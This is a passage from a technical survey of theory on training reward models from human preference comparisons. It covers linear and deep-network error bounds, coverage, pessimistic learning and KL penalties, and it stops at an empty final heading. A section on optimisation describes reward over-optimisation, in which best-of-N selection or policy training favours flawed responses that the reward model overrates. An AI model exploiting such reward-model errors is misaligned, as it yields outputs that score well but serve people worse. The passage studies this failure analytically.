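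Their algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore trains in stages, with the model in each stage competing against the model from the previous one. While the opponent is much worse than the best possible model, each stage improves on it by at least a constant amount of reward. If the largest possible reward difference is R, about R stages are enough to produce an opponent close to the best. Chen and colleagues prove that coming within ε of the best expected reward takes on the order of dR⁷/ε² comparisons, ignoring logarithmic factors.

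For moderate R, this is not obviously an improvement. At R = 10, R⁷ is ten million and e^R is about 22,000, and R⁷ stays larger until R reaches about 21.5. However, 1/γ² grows roughly as e^(2R), and R⁷ is smaller than e^(2R) for R above about 6.6. The theorem also assumes that the win probability itself is a linear function of known features of the pair, rather than a logistic function of a linear reward, although Chen and colleagues describe an extension to more general models.

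They also tested the effect of the opponent by training a Llama model with an existing method, using a reward model in place of human labelers. In one version, both responses in each pair came from the current model; in the other, one came from the starting model. After two rounds, the trained models beat the starting model almost equally often, 86.95% and 86.83% of the time, but their average rewards were −3.35 and −4.09, respectively. One would expect this where the logistic curve is flat, because a difference in reward there barely changes the win rate.

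For linear dueling bandits, Ben Yahmed and colleagues prove a regret bound of order d√T + d³/γ over T rounds, ignoring logarithms, where earlier bounds were of order (1/γ)d√T. The curvature constant γ affects only the second term, which does not grow with T apart from logarithms. This is possible because a successful learner increasingly compares options close to the best one. Their rewards are nearly equal, so the slope is close to 1/4.

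With 10 features and rewards between −5 and 5, the second term is still about 22 million. No learner can lose more than 10 per round, so the bound is informative only after about 2.2 million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms. By the same calculation, the earlier bounds become informative after about 480 million rounds.

Neither result helps with a fixed data set, because both algorithms depend on choosing new comparisons. If the labelers have already voted mostly on very unequal pairs, a better algorithm cannot recover the missing information.

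### What the bound assumes

The estimation bound requires that the features are known in advance and stay fixed during training, that the true reward is exactly linear in those features, and that the votes follow the Bradley-Terry model. If the reward is not linear, there is no true θ* for the estimate to approach. More votes reduce the noise, but they do not remove the error from assuming a linear reward.

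We could allow for such errors by adding an individual value for each response, as in the mixed model that Fang and colleagues describe. But this raises the number of unknowns from d to d + N, and with one vote per pair the fitted gaps are again infinite. The linear model can reduce the number of unknowns from N to d only because it excludes these individual values.

The votes must also be independent, which matters when labelers rank several responses at once. Zhu and colleagues analyse rankings that follow the Plackett-Luce model, which extends the Bradley-Terry model to more than two options. They prove that splitting each ranking into pairs, as OpenAI's team did for InstructGPT, still gives an error of order √(d/n), where n is the number of rankings. A ranking of nine responses therefore counts once in the bound, although it produces 36 pairs. Fitting the Plackett-Luce model to the full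 rankings is more efficient in large samples than splitting them.

When training also changes the features, the reward is no longer linear in the parameters. Zhu and colleagues give a separate bound for smooth nonlinear rewards, where d is the number of trainable parameters. This bound has an extra term that depends on how quickly the reward's gradient changes with the parameters. The term is zero for a linear reward, but otherwise it does not shrink as the number of comparisons grows, and in 2023 they left open how to remove it.

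## Deep networks trained on a fixed set of comparisons

A deep network learns its own features, so the bounds for linear rewards do not apply to it. Theorists have mostly treated the network as a flexible approximator of an unknown reward function. They assume this function is smooth and ask how many comparisons a network of suitable size needs to estimate it accurately.

### Approximation, estimation and optimisation

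The error of a trained reward model has three sources. Approximation error is the distance between the true reward and the closest function the network can represent. Estimation error arises because the function that best fits a finite set of votes may be the wrong one. Optimisation error is the gap between the training loss the network reaches and the lowest it could reach.

Sun and colleagues start from an inequality that adds up the three. Ignoring constants and logarithms, it is

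error in predicted probabilities ≤ approximation error + optimisation error + s/n,

where n is the number of comparisons and s is the number of nonzero weights in the network. For a linear model with the right features, the approximation error is zero, the optimisation error is negligible because the loss is convex, and s/n is the familiar d/n.

A larger network reduces the approximation error but increases s/n. With many inputs, the network has to grow very quickly to reduce the error. Suppose we approximate a function of d inputs by dividing the input space into cubes of side h and fitting a simple formula in each. If the function has bounded second derivatives, the error is of order h², so halving it means dividing h by √2, which multiplies the number of cubes by (√2)^d. For d = 768, a common length for embeddings in small language models, this factor is 2^384. The ReLU networks that Sun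 and colleagues analyse, which are built from linear maps and max(x, 0), need the same growth in nonzero weights, up to logarithmic factors.

### A bound on the predicted probabilities

In the theorem of Sun and colleagues, a fixed, known embedding turns each prompt-response pair into d numbers between 0 and 1. The true reward is an unknown function of these numbers with smoothness β, where β = 2 roughly means bounded second derivatives. A ReLU network with L layers maps the embedding to a score, and the Bradley-Terry model converts these scores into win probabilities.

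The theorem measures error by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the true and predicted probabilities. If a wins with true probability p and predicted probability q, the divergence is

p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

For a true probability of 73% and a prediction of 88%, the KL divergence is 0.083. If the prediction is 100%, the divergence is infinite, because b sometimes wins, which the model gives probability zero. Sun and colleagues therefore cap each logarithm at a number B, which is at least 2. Averaging over pairs gives the truncated KL risk, R_B.

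The theorem also limits how often win probabilities are close to 0 or 1. It requires a constant C and an exponent τ between 0 and 1 such that, for every t, either response's probability of winning is below t on at most a fraction C·t^τ of the pairs. For large n, the bound is

R_B ≤ C′ · B · L · φ_n · log² n, where φ_n = c · n^(−(1+τ)β / ((1+τ)β + d)).

Here c is between 2 and 16, and C′ does not depend on n. The bound holds if the optimisation error is no larger than a constant times the right-hand side. The network must also have a depth of at least order log n, about nφ_n log n nonzero weights, and no weight above 1 in absolute value.

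A network with about M^(d/β) nonzero weights approximates the reward to within order 1/M, which adds about M^(−(1+τ)) to the risk. Estimation error adds about M^(d/β)/n. Choosing M to make these two terms equal gives the exponent of n in φ_n.

When τ = 0, there is no limit on how extreme the probabilities can be. But a reward with bounded derivatives on a bounded space is itself bounded, so τ = 1 is always possible with a large enough C. For example, if rewards lie between −5 and 5, every response wins with probability at least σ(−10), so C = 1/σ(−10), or about 22,000, is enough.

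Scoring both responses with the same network tightens the bound. A general classifier that took both embeddings as input would have 2d inputs, so 2d would replace d in the exponent. It would also give no score for a single response, and swapping the two responses might not reverse its prediction.

Sun and colleagues divide the bound by the slope of the logistic function to get a bound on reward differences. As in the linear case, the resulting bound is weak for pairs with very different rewards. It also holds only on most of the embedding space, so a few responses may have large errors.

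### From reward error to regret

Luo, Ge and colleagues (2025) prove a theorem about regret in *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks*. Every prompt has the same K options, and the learner picks the one with the highest fitted reward. Regret is averaged over prompts rather than summed over rounds.

They first bound the squared reward error E², which is summed over the K options and averaged over prompts, after shifting the rewards for each prompt so that they add up to zero. With probability at least 1 − δ,

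E² ≤ (C ℓ / (γ κ)) · [ √K (⌊β⌋ + 1)⁴ d^(⌊β⌋+1) log² n · n^(−β/(d+2β)) + √(log(1/δ)/n) ].

Here C is a universal constant, ℓ is the largest possible logistic loss on one comparison, γ is the curvature constant, d is the number of inputs and ⌊β⌋ is β rounded down. The number κ is a positive lower bound on λ₂, the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian of the comparison graph on the K options, so this graph must be connected. The bound requires bounded rewards and a fitted network that exactly minimises the training loss, so it does not account for optimisation error.

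The proof gives each option its own sub-network, so a comparison between two options improves their estimates for similar prompts but does not help estimate a third option. The bound therefore does not benefit from sharing parameters across options, only across prompts. A language model's possible responses also differ from prompt to prompt, so there is usually no fixed list of K options.

A reward error leads to regret only if it changes which option comes first, and this is less likely when the best option is far ahead. The margin condition formalises this. It requires a constant c and an exponent α between 0 and 1 such that, for every alternative option and every t between 0 and 1/2, the best option's win probability is within t of one half on at most a fraction

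c · t^(α/(1−α))

of the prompts. For example, if there are two options and the better one's win probability is uniformly distributed between 50% and 100%, the condition holds with α = 1/2 and c = 2. A larger α means fewer close contests. With the margin condition, Luo and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ c₁ · (E²)^(1/(3−2α)),

where c₁ depends on K, the largest reward and the margin constant. Without the condition, the exponent is 1/3, as if α were 0.

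The bound follows from treating mistakes that lose at most some threshold η of reward separately from those that lose more. The smaller mistakes can happen only on prompts where the best option leads by at most η. These are at most a fraction of order η^(α/(1−α)) of all prompts, so the smaller mistakes contribute at most about η^(1/(1−α)) to the regret. A larger mistake requires reward errors that add up to more than η on that prompt, which by Markov's inequality happens on at most a fraction of order E²/η² of prompts. Choosing η to balance the two contributions gives the exponent. If E² = 0.01, for instance, then ignoring c₁ the regret bound is 0.22 without a margin condition, 0.1 with α = 1/2 and close to 0.01 as α approaches 1.

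Without a margin condition, the exponent can be improved from 1/3 to 1/2. The network picks the option with the highest fitted reward, so the true loss on a prompt is at most the error on the best option plus the error on the chosen one. Averaging over prompts gives a regret of at most √2 · E.

### The numbers for 768 inputs

With 768 inputs, β = 2 and no margin condition, the regret bound of Luo and colleagues falls as n to the power −2/(772 × 3), or −1/1,158. Doubling the number of comparisons reduces the bound by 0.06%. Halving the bound requires about 2^1,158 times as many comparisons, a number with 349 digits. The √2 · E argument reduces this factor to 2^772, which makes no practical difference.

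The table shows the factor by which the number of comparisons must grow to halve each bound, ignoring logarithms.

| Bound | 768 inputs | 10 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Truncated KL risk, τ = 0 | 2^385 | 64 |
| Truncated KL risk, τ = 1 | 2^193 | 11 |
| Regret, no margin condition | 2^1,158 | 2.1 million |
| Regret, α = 1/2 | 2^772 | 16,000 |
| Regret, α close to 1 | 2^386 | 128 |

The logarithmic factors weaken the bound further. If L is as small as the theorem of Sun and colleagues allows, their bound for τ = 0 is proportional to log³ n · n^(−1/385), which increases with n until n exceeds 10^500. For the 160,000 comparisons in HH-RLHF, φ_n alone is about 7.7, whereas a model that predicts 50% for every pair has a KL risk of at most log 2, or 0.69.

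Luo and colleagues also give formulas for the size of the network. For 768 inputs, β = 2 and 160,000 comparisons, the width is about 465 billion units and the depth is nearly 900,000 layers.

Unlike Zhu and colleagues' bound for nonlinear rewards, both theorems prove that the error tends to zero for every reward function of the assumed smoothness. But the guarantee has to cover even the most complicated smooth functions of 768 inputs, and the rewards that people's judgements follow may be far simpler.

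### Simpler rewards and smaller weights

Embeddings may have many coordinates but vary in only a few independent ways. If they lie near a 10-dimensional surface, the 768 in the exponents could perhaps be replaced by 10, as in the last column of the table. Luo and colleagues cite results of this kind for regression but do not prove one for comparisons. The dimension would also have to be very low, because going from 10 to 50 dimensions raises the smallest factor in the table from 11 to about 12,000.

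The exponent also improves if we assume a smoother reward. With d = 768 inputs and smoothness β = 768, halving the regret bound without a margin condition would take only 512 times as many comparisons. However, the bound on E² contains the factor d^(⌊β⌋+1), which here equals 768^769.

Norm-based bounds depend on the size of the weights rather than their number. For a linear reward whose differences cannot exceed 10, a standard argument shows that the expected logistic loss exceeds the training loss by at most 20/√n on average, where n is the number of comparisons. With 160,000 comparisons this is 0.05, regardless of the embedding's dimension. For a deep network, such bounds typically contain the product of the factors by which each layer can stretch its input. If each of 24 layers can double its input, the product is about 17 million, and the bound is useless unless n is enormous.

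Norm-based bounds also apply only to the loss on new comparisons from the same source. They do not address approximation error or the rewards of responses unlike those compared.

PAC-Bayes bounds let training choose a probability distribution over predictors and charge a penalty for its divergence from a prior distribution fixed in advance. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *VRM*, derive one for a reward model that represents each prompt by random weights on several objectives and each response by random features. Their bound on the error rate for new comparisons is

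training error rate + √((D + log(1/δ) + 2.5 log n + 8) / (2n − 1)),

where D is the sum, over all n training comparisons, of the KL divergence between the model's distributions for that comparison and the prior. Usually a PAC-Bayes bound improves with more data because the divergence grows more slowly than n. Here every comparison adds its own term. If the average term is k, the square root tends to √(k/2) instead of zero.

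The bound is never below one half. Under the prior, the features of the winning and losing responses have the same distribution, so the model errs on at least half the comparisons. Pinsker's inequality limits how far an event's probability can change for a given divergence, so the training error rate is at least 1/2 − √(D/(2n)). The bound adds to this rate a square root larger than √(D/(2n)), so the total is always above 1/2. Liu and colleagues present the result as a tighter guarantee than an ordinary reward model has, but it does not guarantee better accuracy than a coin toss.

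### A bound computed from the trained parameters

In *A Tighter Bound for Reward Learning in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) study the same parameter errors as Zhu and colleagues. They assume that some parameter vector θ* of bounded norm gives the true reward exactly. They also assume that the reward and its first two derivatives with respect to the parameters are bounded, and that the second derivatives change at a bounded rate.

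Let g_i be the gradient, with respect to the parameters, of the reward difference in comparison i. The matrix

Σ = (1/n) Σ_i g_i g_iᵀ

plays the role of S in the linear case and equals S if the reward is linear. If its smallest eigenvalue at θ* is positive and the allowed parameter vectors are short enough, the error bound tends to zero as n grows. This removes the constant term in Zhu and colleagues' bound. In the earlier proof, that term came from bounding the reward's second derivatives at their worst. Chen and colleagues use the fact that these derivatives are multiplied by voting errors, which average out.

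Since θ* is unknown, a second theorem evaluates Σ at the fitted parameters instead. The gradients can then be computed from the trained network, but the bound still requires limits on the derivatives and the curvature constant.

The smallest eigenvalue of Σ is zero for the networks in use. The rank of Σ is at most n, so it is singular whenever there are more parameters than comparisons. OpenAI's reward model for InstructGPT had 6 billion parameters. More data would not make Σ invertible, because in a ReLU network we can double the weights into a hidden unit and halve the weights out of it without changing any score. The gradient in that direction is zero for every response, so Σ is singular whatever the data set. A transformer has the same problem, since two of the matrices in each attention head affect its output only through their product. As Chen and colleagues acknowledge, the bound is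 vacuous when Σ is singular. Many parameter vectors then give the same rewards, so the distance to one of them is not a sensible measure of error.

Even a small model needs many comparisons. Their experiment uses a simulated running robot and a reward model with 84 parameters. From the formulas in the second theorem, one can work out that with d parameters the error bound is at least

2d · √(8 log(2d/δ) / n),

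even if the gradients are spread evenly in all directions and every logistic slope is 1/4. For 84 parameters, 150 comparisons and δ = 0.05, this is about 110. Getting it down to 1 would take about 1.8 million comparisons.

The matrix can still be useful for choosing data. Trained on 100 comparisons, the robot's reward model predicted 73.4% of preferences correctly. Another 50 random samples raised this to 77.4%, while 50 samples chosen to increase the matrix's smallest eigenvalue raised it to 96.4%. The selected data helped far more than expected from the numerical bound, though this is a single small task.

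### Correct order and ordinary classifiers

Since picking the best of several responses requires only the correct order, Sun and colleagues also prove a guarantee on the order for models that agree with the annotators on most pairs. Suppose a model agrees with at least a fraction 1 − δε of the labels, where ε is below 0.15 and δ is below 1. Its order is then correct on at least a fraction

1 − 4ε − δ − κ

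of the pairs, where κ is the fraction of pairs on which the annotators themselves are not accurate enough.

The proposition requires very clean labels. Since δε is below 0.15, the model must disagree with fewer than 15% of them, whereas OpenAI's reward models disagreed with about 28% of their labelers' judgements. Even at 99% agreement, the best choice of ε and δ guarantees the correct order on only a fraction 0.6 − κ of pairs, where κ is, for that choice, the fraction of pairs on which annotators are right less than 97% of the time. A simple count gives a better guarantee. The model's order can be wrong only if the model disagrees with the label or the label is wrong, so with 99% agreement and 5% wrong labels, the order is correct on at least 94% of pairs.

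An ordinary classifier can replace the Bradley-Terry loss. Each comparison becomes two training examples, with the winner labelled 1 and the loser labelled 0. The classifier estimates the probability that a response beats a typical opponent, and the log-odds are the response's score. Because the classifier takes one response at a time, it can be a method that doesn't handle pairs, such as an ensemble of decision trees.

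Ranking responses by the classifier's predicted chance of winning preserves the true order if all responses face the same distribution of opponents, since a better response then wins more often. It can fail across prompts when labelers compare only responses to the same prompt. Suppose one response has reward 1 and its opponents have reward 0, while a response to another prompt has reward 3 and its opponents have reward 4. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the first wins 73% of the time and the second 27%, so an accurate classifier ranks the first higher even though its reward is lower. Responses to the same prompt usually face opponents drawn in the same way, which avoids this problem. The classifier's scores are suitable for choosing among responses to one prompt, but they do not estimate the Bradley-Terry rewards.

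### More than 12,000 training runs

Sun and colleagues compared the two losses on fixed embeddings. They generated responses to prompts from two public data sets about helpfulness and harmlessness, using Gemma models with 2 and 7 billion parameters and a Llama 3 model with 8 billion, each with and without additional fine-tuning. An existing reward model, which they call the golden reward model, replaced human annotators. They labeled the response it scored higher as preferred with probability σ(bΔ), where Δ is the difference between its two scores and b controls how reliable the labels are. They varied b so that between 5% and 38% of the labels were wrong.

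Sun and colleagues did 12,960 runs, one for each combination of the six models, two data sets, three ways of selecting responses, six noise levels, four amounts of data, three reward-model designs and five random seeds. The three designs were a small neural network with the Bradley-Terry loss, the same kind of network trained as a classifier, and a classifier made of decision trees. The study could be this large because each run only had to fit a small model to stored embeddings, which took less than half an hour on one processor core. For each test prompt, the trained reward model picked the best of 500 responses, and Sun and colleagues recorded how much this improved the golden score.

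The classifiers generally did better, and their performance fell less as the labels got noisier, but the Bradley-Terry network was better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. The simulated votes follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, with rewards equal to b times the golden scores, so misspecified vote probabilities cannot explain the classifiers' advantage. However, the small networks may not be able to reproduce the golden scores from the embeddings.

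Sun and colleagues trained models on 5,000, 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 labels to measure the effect of more data. The classifiers beat the Bradley-Terry network at each size and improved more consistently as labels were added. For 768 inputs and τ = 0, an eightfold increase in data would reduce φ_n by only about 0.5%. The clear gains over this range therefore suggest that the golden score is much easier to learn from embeddings than the hardest smooth function is. They do not establish a scaling law, because the study tested only four sizes and measured improvement in golden score after selection, not accuracy on new comparisons.

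### Comparing responses to different prompts

In comparing annotation designs, Sun and colleagues found that training on pairs of responses to different prompts generally gave better reward models than training on same-prompt pairs. They attribute this to the larger reward differences in cross-prompt pairs, which make the labels more reliable. If b = 1 and the rewards for each prompt have a Gaussian distribution with variance 1, about 67.5% of same-prompt labels are correct. If the average reward also varies between prompts, with variance 3, the reward of a randomly chosen response has variance 4, and about 77.8% of cross-prompt labels are correct.

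A further experiment supports this explanation. Sun and colleagues took ten responses to each prompt and paired either the two middle-ranked ones or the best and the worst. With the middle-ranked pairs, same-prompt training often failed to produce a useful reward model, and cross-prompt pairs helped greatly. With the best and worst responses, the advantage of cross-prompt pairs shrank. Random same-prompt pairs differed in reward about as little as the middle-ranked pairs.

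Larger differences help only up to a point, because a vote with a near-certain result carries little information. If responses differ in a single feature, a vote is most informative about that feature's coefficient when the reward difference is about 2.4 and the better response wins 92% of the time. Wider differences can therefore help here, even though converting probabilities to rewards works best for close pairs.

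It is uncertain whether labels from human annotators would bring the same benefit. The golden reward model scores every answer, so it can compare an answer about cooking with one about tax law, but a person may have no stable view of which is better. If annotators mostly judge which prompt is more pleasant or important, the extra labels will be reliable but irrelevant to choosing a response.

### Simulations of network size and label quality

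Luo and colleagues tested their theory on artificial data with 10 inputs and two options. They trained networks on 16,384 comparisons, with widths from 4 to 4,096, depths from 3 to 13 and up to about 20 million parameters. Regret fell and then rose as the networks grew, as one would expect if approximation error dominates in small networks and estimation error in large ones. Many sizes came close to the lowest regret, so the researchers did not need to know the smoothness of the reward in advance.

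The networks were much smaller than the theorem prescribes. With 10 inputs and β = 2, its formula gives a width of about a million. The rewards were relatively simple, since each depended on the 10 inputs only through one weighted sum of their sines. Good results on these rewards do not show that a network could learn an arbitrary smooth function of 10 inputs from 16,384 comparisons.

In a second experiment, they replaced between 10% and 80% of the win probabilities with random values between 40% and 60%. As the proportion replaced grew, regret increased and varied more between runs. This confirms that ambiguous labels are harmful, but it does not directly test the margin condition, because the votes became less informative while the true rewards, and therefore the best option's lead, stayed the same.

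### Fixed embeddings and fully fine-tuned models

Sun and colleagues leave out fine-tuning of the language model to study the reward model separately from the embedding. Their theorem assumes that the true reward is a function of the given embedding. If a correct answer and a subtly wrong one have almost the same embedding, a smooth reward must give them almost the same value, however many votes are collected. Fine-tuning can move the two embeddings apart.

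But fine-tuning also makes the embedding depend on the votes, so the theorem no longer applies. A workaround would be to fine-tune on part of the data and fit a new scoring network on the rest, because the embedding is fixed given the first part. The bound would still have the exponents in the table, and it would not establish whether the new embedding contains the information needed to predict the true reward.

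Treating the text itself as the input does not solve the problem, because a reward does not change smoothly, in any obvious sense, with a sequence of words. Adding "not", for example, can turn a correct answer into a wrong one. Counting parameters does not help either, because with 6 billion weights and 160,000 comparisons, the ratio s/n is 37,500.

Optimisation error, as the theorem defines it, also becomes large. A network of that size could probably fit nearly every vote and bring the training loss close to zero. But if the true win probabilities are all 73%, a model that predicts them correctly has an average loss of 0.58. Stopping training early to avoid overfitting may therefore leave the training loss far above its minimum and produce a better reward model. A theorem that requires nearly complete minimisation cannot explain why early stopping works.

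Predictive accuracy has a much simpler guarantee. If we set aside 10,000 independent comparisons and test the finished model on them once, Hoeffding's inequality puts its true accuracy within 1.4 percentage points of the measured accuracy, with 95% confidence. This holds for a network of any size, however it was trained. It applies only to new comparisons from the same source as the test set, and it does not bound the regret from choosing the highest-scoring response.

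## Which comparisons support which choices

Held-out accuracy averages over typical pairs, but the highest-scoring response is rarely typical. Picking it selects partly for quality and partly for errors that raise the score.

### How optimisation finds the errors

Suppose the true rewards of a language model's responses have a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and a reward model gives 999 in 1,000 responses exactly the right score. The other one has a flaw that the reward model scores highly, so its true reward is −5 but its score is 10. This reward model orders about 99.8% of random pairs correctly. The table shows what happens when we sample N responses and return the one with the highest score.

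| N | Average score of the chosen response | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 16 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 7.5 | −2.0 |

As N grows, the score keeps rising, but the true reward rises and then falls. It rises at first because a larger sample contains better ordinary responses, and later falls because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a flawed one. Researchers call this reward over-optimisation. Zhu and colleagues cite Gao and co-authors, who observed it in 2022 when they optimised policies against learned reward models. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) cites reports from 2023 and 2025 that picking the best of too many samples can also make the output worse.

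Ordinary noise inflates the winning score too. If 500 responses are equally good and their scores have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, the winner's score is about 1.5 too high on average. Choosing that response does no harm, but its score wrongly suggests a large improvement.

### Coverage for linear rewards

The estimation bound for linear rewards limits the average error on the compared pairs, through the covariance matrix S of their feature differences. To apply it to a choice, let u be the difference between the feature vectors of any two options. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality,

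error in their reward difference ≤ ‖θ̂ − θ*‖_S · √(uᵀS⁻¹u).

The last factor measures coverage, and a small value means good coverage. If a fraction q of the comparisons have the feature difference u, the factor is at most 1/√q, so 1% of the comparisons are enough to keep it at or below 10. If u has a component in a direction along which no compared pair differs, the factor is infinite.

A greedy learner picks the option with the highest fitted reward. It loses at most the error in the estimated reward difference between that option and the best one. Because errors affect which option it picks, a guarantee for the greedy choice requires good coverage of every option that might have the highest fitted reward.

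Zhu and colleagues prove that the greedy choice can fail with only four options, and their example simplifies to two features. The true coefficients are (−1, 0.1). All votes but one compare a with b, which differ only in the second feature. The remaining vote compares b with c, which differ only in the first. Although c is better by 1, b has a 27% chance of winning this vote. If b wins, the fitted first coefficient is as large as the limits on the coefficients allow. The table assumes limits of −2 and 2, and 10,000 votes between a and b.

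| Option | Features | True reward | Fitted reward if b beats c | Pessimistic reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 2.1 | −1.94 |
| b | (1, 0) | −1 | 2 | −2 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.06 |

The greedy learner picks a and loses 1 compared with d. Votes between a and b give no information about the first feature, so the expected loss stays at 0.27 or more however many of these votes we collect.

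The last column shows the lowest reward still plausible given the votes. A single win for b is compatible with a first coefficient of −2, which would give b a 12% chance of winning. The second coefficient has a standard error of about 0.02, so 0.06 is two standard errors below its estimate. A pessimistic learner picks d, which has the highest value in this column.

### The guarantee for pessimistic choices

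In the algorithm of Zhu and colleagues, the learner values each policy at its fitted reward minus a penalty for uncertainty. A policy is a rule for choosing a response to each prompt. With probability at least 1 − δ, and with S invertible, the reward lost by the chosen policy is at most

(C/γ) · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n) · √(uᵀS⁻¹u).

Here u is the average feature vector of the best policy's choices minus a fixed reference vector v. The bound depends only on how well the comparisons cover the best policy. Very uncertain rewards for other options don't weaken it, because the penalty keeps the learner from choosing those options by mistake. The same bound holds if we replace the best policy with any other, so the learner does nearly as well as the best policy that the data cover well. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor.

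The reference vector is necessary because comparisons determine only differences in reward. If two options have the features (1, 1) and (1, 0), comparisons between them never determine the first coefficient, so the uncertainty about either reward alone is unlimited. The first option has a coverage factor of 1 when measured relative to the second. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

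A pessimistic learner can also reject the best option. If the true first coefficient in the example were 1, a would be the best option, with a reward of 1.1. The learner would still choose d and lose 1, because one vote is too little evidence for a.

### Coverage for general reward functions

The definition extends to reward functions that are not linear. Let e be the error of a reward function r in the class, that is, r minus the true reward. The coverage factor of a policy is the largest possible value, over the class, of

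|average of e(policy's choice) − e(reference choice)| / √(average of (e(a) − e(b))² over compared pairs).

The ratio is large if some reward function is nearly right on the compared pairs but wrong about the policy's choices. For linear rewards, it equals √(uᵀS⁻¹u).

Zhan and co-authors published a version of the pessimistic approach for general classes of reward functions in 2023. The learner keeps every reward function that fits the votes almost as well as the best one. It scores each policy by the lowest value, relative to the reference, that any of these functions assigns to it, and picks the policy with the highest score. If the true reward is among the functions kept, the chosen policy's true value is at least its score, which is at least the best policy's score. The best policy's score is below its true value by at most that policy's coverage factor times the root-mean-square error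 on the compared pairs. For a class of M functions, this error is of order (1/γ)√(log(M/δ)/n) by standard likelihood arguments.

Searching all the parameter settings of a neural network that fit the votes is impractical, so Zhu and colleagues point to heuristic substitutes from offline reinforcement learning, which trains policies on data collected in advance. The coverage factor may also be infinite: if a network can change the score of one new response without changing any score in the training data, the votes do not limit the error for that response. The guarantee therefore requires a class that rules out such changes, and it is hard to check whether a large network belongs to one.

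### What a KL penalty secures

Zhu and colleagues regard the usual penalty for departing from the starting policy, measured by KL divergence, as a practical form of pessimism.

The penalty limits how far the policy can move. If scores span a range R and the penalty has strength β, no response becomes more than e^(R/β) times as probable as it was under the starting policy. Over-optimisation is also limited if score errors under the starting policy are Gaussian. If those errors have standard deviation s and the trained policy has KL divergence D from the starting one, the average overestimate grows by at most s√(2D), which is about 2.2 for s = 0.5 and D = 10.

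The second limit does not hold when errors are rare but large. In the earlier example with flawed responses, penalised training with β = 1 raises the flawed responses' share of the output from 0.1% to 93% and lowers the average true reward to −4.6. With β = 3, their share is only 2.6%, but the average true reward is 0.2, compared with 1.8 for the best of 100 samples.

The penalty also does not depend on which comparisons people made. Suppose that in the four-option example the starting policy picks each option equally often and b has won its one vote against c. With β = 1, training lowers the average true reward from −0.45 to −0.83. A stronger penalty would reduce this loss, but it would hold back the move from c to d just as much, even though thousands of votes support that move. A pessimistic learner would treat that move differently from the move from c to b, which only one vote supports.

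*Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (2024) gives bounds for KL-penalised training with linear rewards. The bounds still depend on how well the comparisons cover the relevant features, and they include a term for the reward lost by optimising the penalised objective instead of the reward itself. This term can be large unless the best policy, the best penalised policy and the policy that produced the data are close together.

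### Margin and connectivity

Coverage of one policy is the relevant quantity for a single choice. To predict how well a reward model ranks a whole set of target pairs, Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, use two other quantities. The margin of a pair is the difference between the two true rewards. The connectivity degree, written ρ here, describes how well the training pairs cover the target pairs. For two reward functions f and g in the class, let h = f − g. Then ρ is the smallest possible value of

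average of (h(a) − h(b))² over training pairs / average of (h(a) − h(b))² over target pairs.

When ρ is small, two reward functions can almost agree on the training pairs and disagree strongly on the target pairs, so the votes hardly distinguish them. If each target pair compares a choice of the best policy with a choice of the reference policy, the coverage factor is at most 1/√ρ. However, a high ρ for random pairs does not guarantee good coverage of the unusual responses that optimisation finds.

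By definition, the mean squared error on target pairs is at most 1/ρ times that on training pairs. If the class contains the true reward and all its rewards are bounded, Pukdee and colleagues show that with probability at least 1 − δ,

mean squared error on target pairs ≤ (C / (ργ)) · (𝓡 + M√(log(2/δ)/n)).

Here M depends on the reward range, and 𝓡 is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the reward differences in the class can match random signs on the training pairs. For linear rewards with bounded parameters, 𝓡 is of order 1/√n. Halving ρ then requires four times as many comparisons, and halving the root-mean-square error requires 16 times as many. Under the specialised linear bound, these factors are two and four.

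The margin determines how much error a ranking can tolerate. A pair keeps its correct order whenever the error in the reward difference is smaller than the margin. By Markov's inequality, the error exceeds k on at most a fraction E²/k² of pairs, where E² is the mean squared error, so for every k,

accuracy ≥ (fraction of target pairs with margin at least k) − E²/k².

For example, if 90% of target pairs have a margin of at least 1 and the bound on E² is 0.04, accuracy is at least 86%. If ρ is half as large, the bound on E² doubles to 0.08 and the guaranteed accuracy drops to 82%. Wide margins also have a drawback, because a larger reward range makes the curvature constant γ smaller.

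Pukdee and colleagues tested the effect of connectivity on an artificial problem with 16 items and a small neural network. They varied how often high-scoring items appeared as the rejected response. They estimated connectivity by training two networks to agree on the training pairs but disagree on the target pairs. This search can miss the worst case, so the true values may be lower than the estimates. With an almost even mix, the estimated connectivity was about 4, on a scale twice that of ρ. It fell to 0.006 when the rejected items were nearly always high-scoring and to 0.03 when they were nearly always low-scoring. Low connectivity reliably went with poor accuracy, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy.

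### Connectivity and the comparison graph

If each option has its own value and target pairs are drawn uniformly from N options, ρ equals Nλ₂/2, where λ₂ is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the graph Laplacian. Pukdee and colleagues' main definition divides by a variance, which gives Nλ₂ instead. For 100 options, ρ is about 1 if all pairs are compared equally often, about 0.5 if the comparisons form a star, and about 0.0005 if they form a path. It is zero if the graph is disconnected.

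For linear rewards, ρ is the smallest value of vᵀSv / vᵀTv over all parameter directions v, where T is the covariance matrix of the feature differences in the target pairs. A disconnected graph no longer implies ρ = 0. In the earlier example of 1,000 responses in 500 pairs, ρ is zero if each response has its own value, but it can be positive if rewards are linear in 10 features. A connected graph doesn't guarantee that ρ is positive either. If a feature is the same in all compared responses but varies among new ones, ρ is zero for pairs of new responses.

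Enlarging the reward class cannot raise ρ, because the minimum then covers more pairs of functions. Pukdee and colleagues therefore suggest calculating ρ for a linear model first. If the linear model has low connectivity, so does any class that contains it. A high value is less informative, since a fully fine-tuned network may have much lower connectivity.

### Connectivity in four preference data sets

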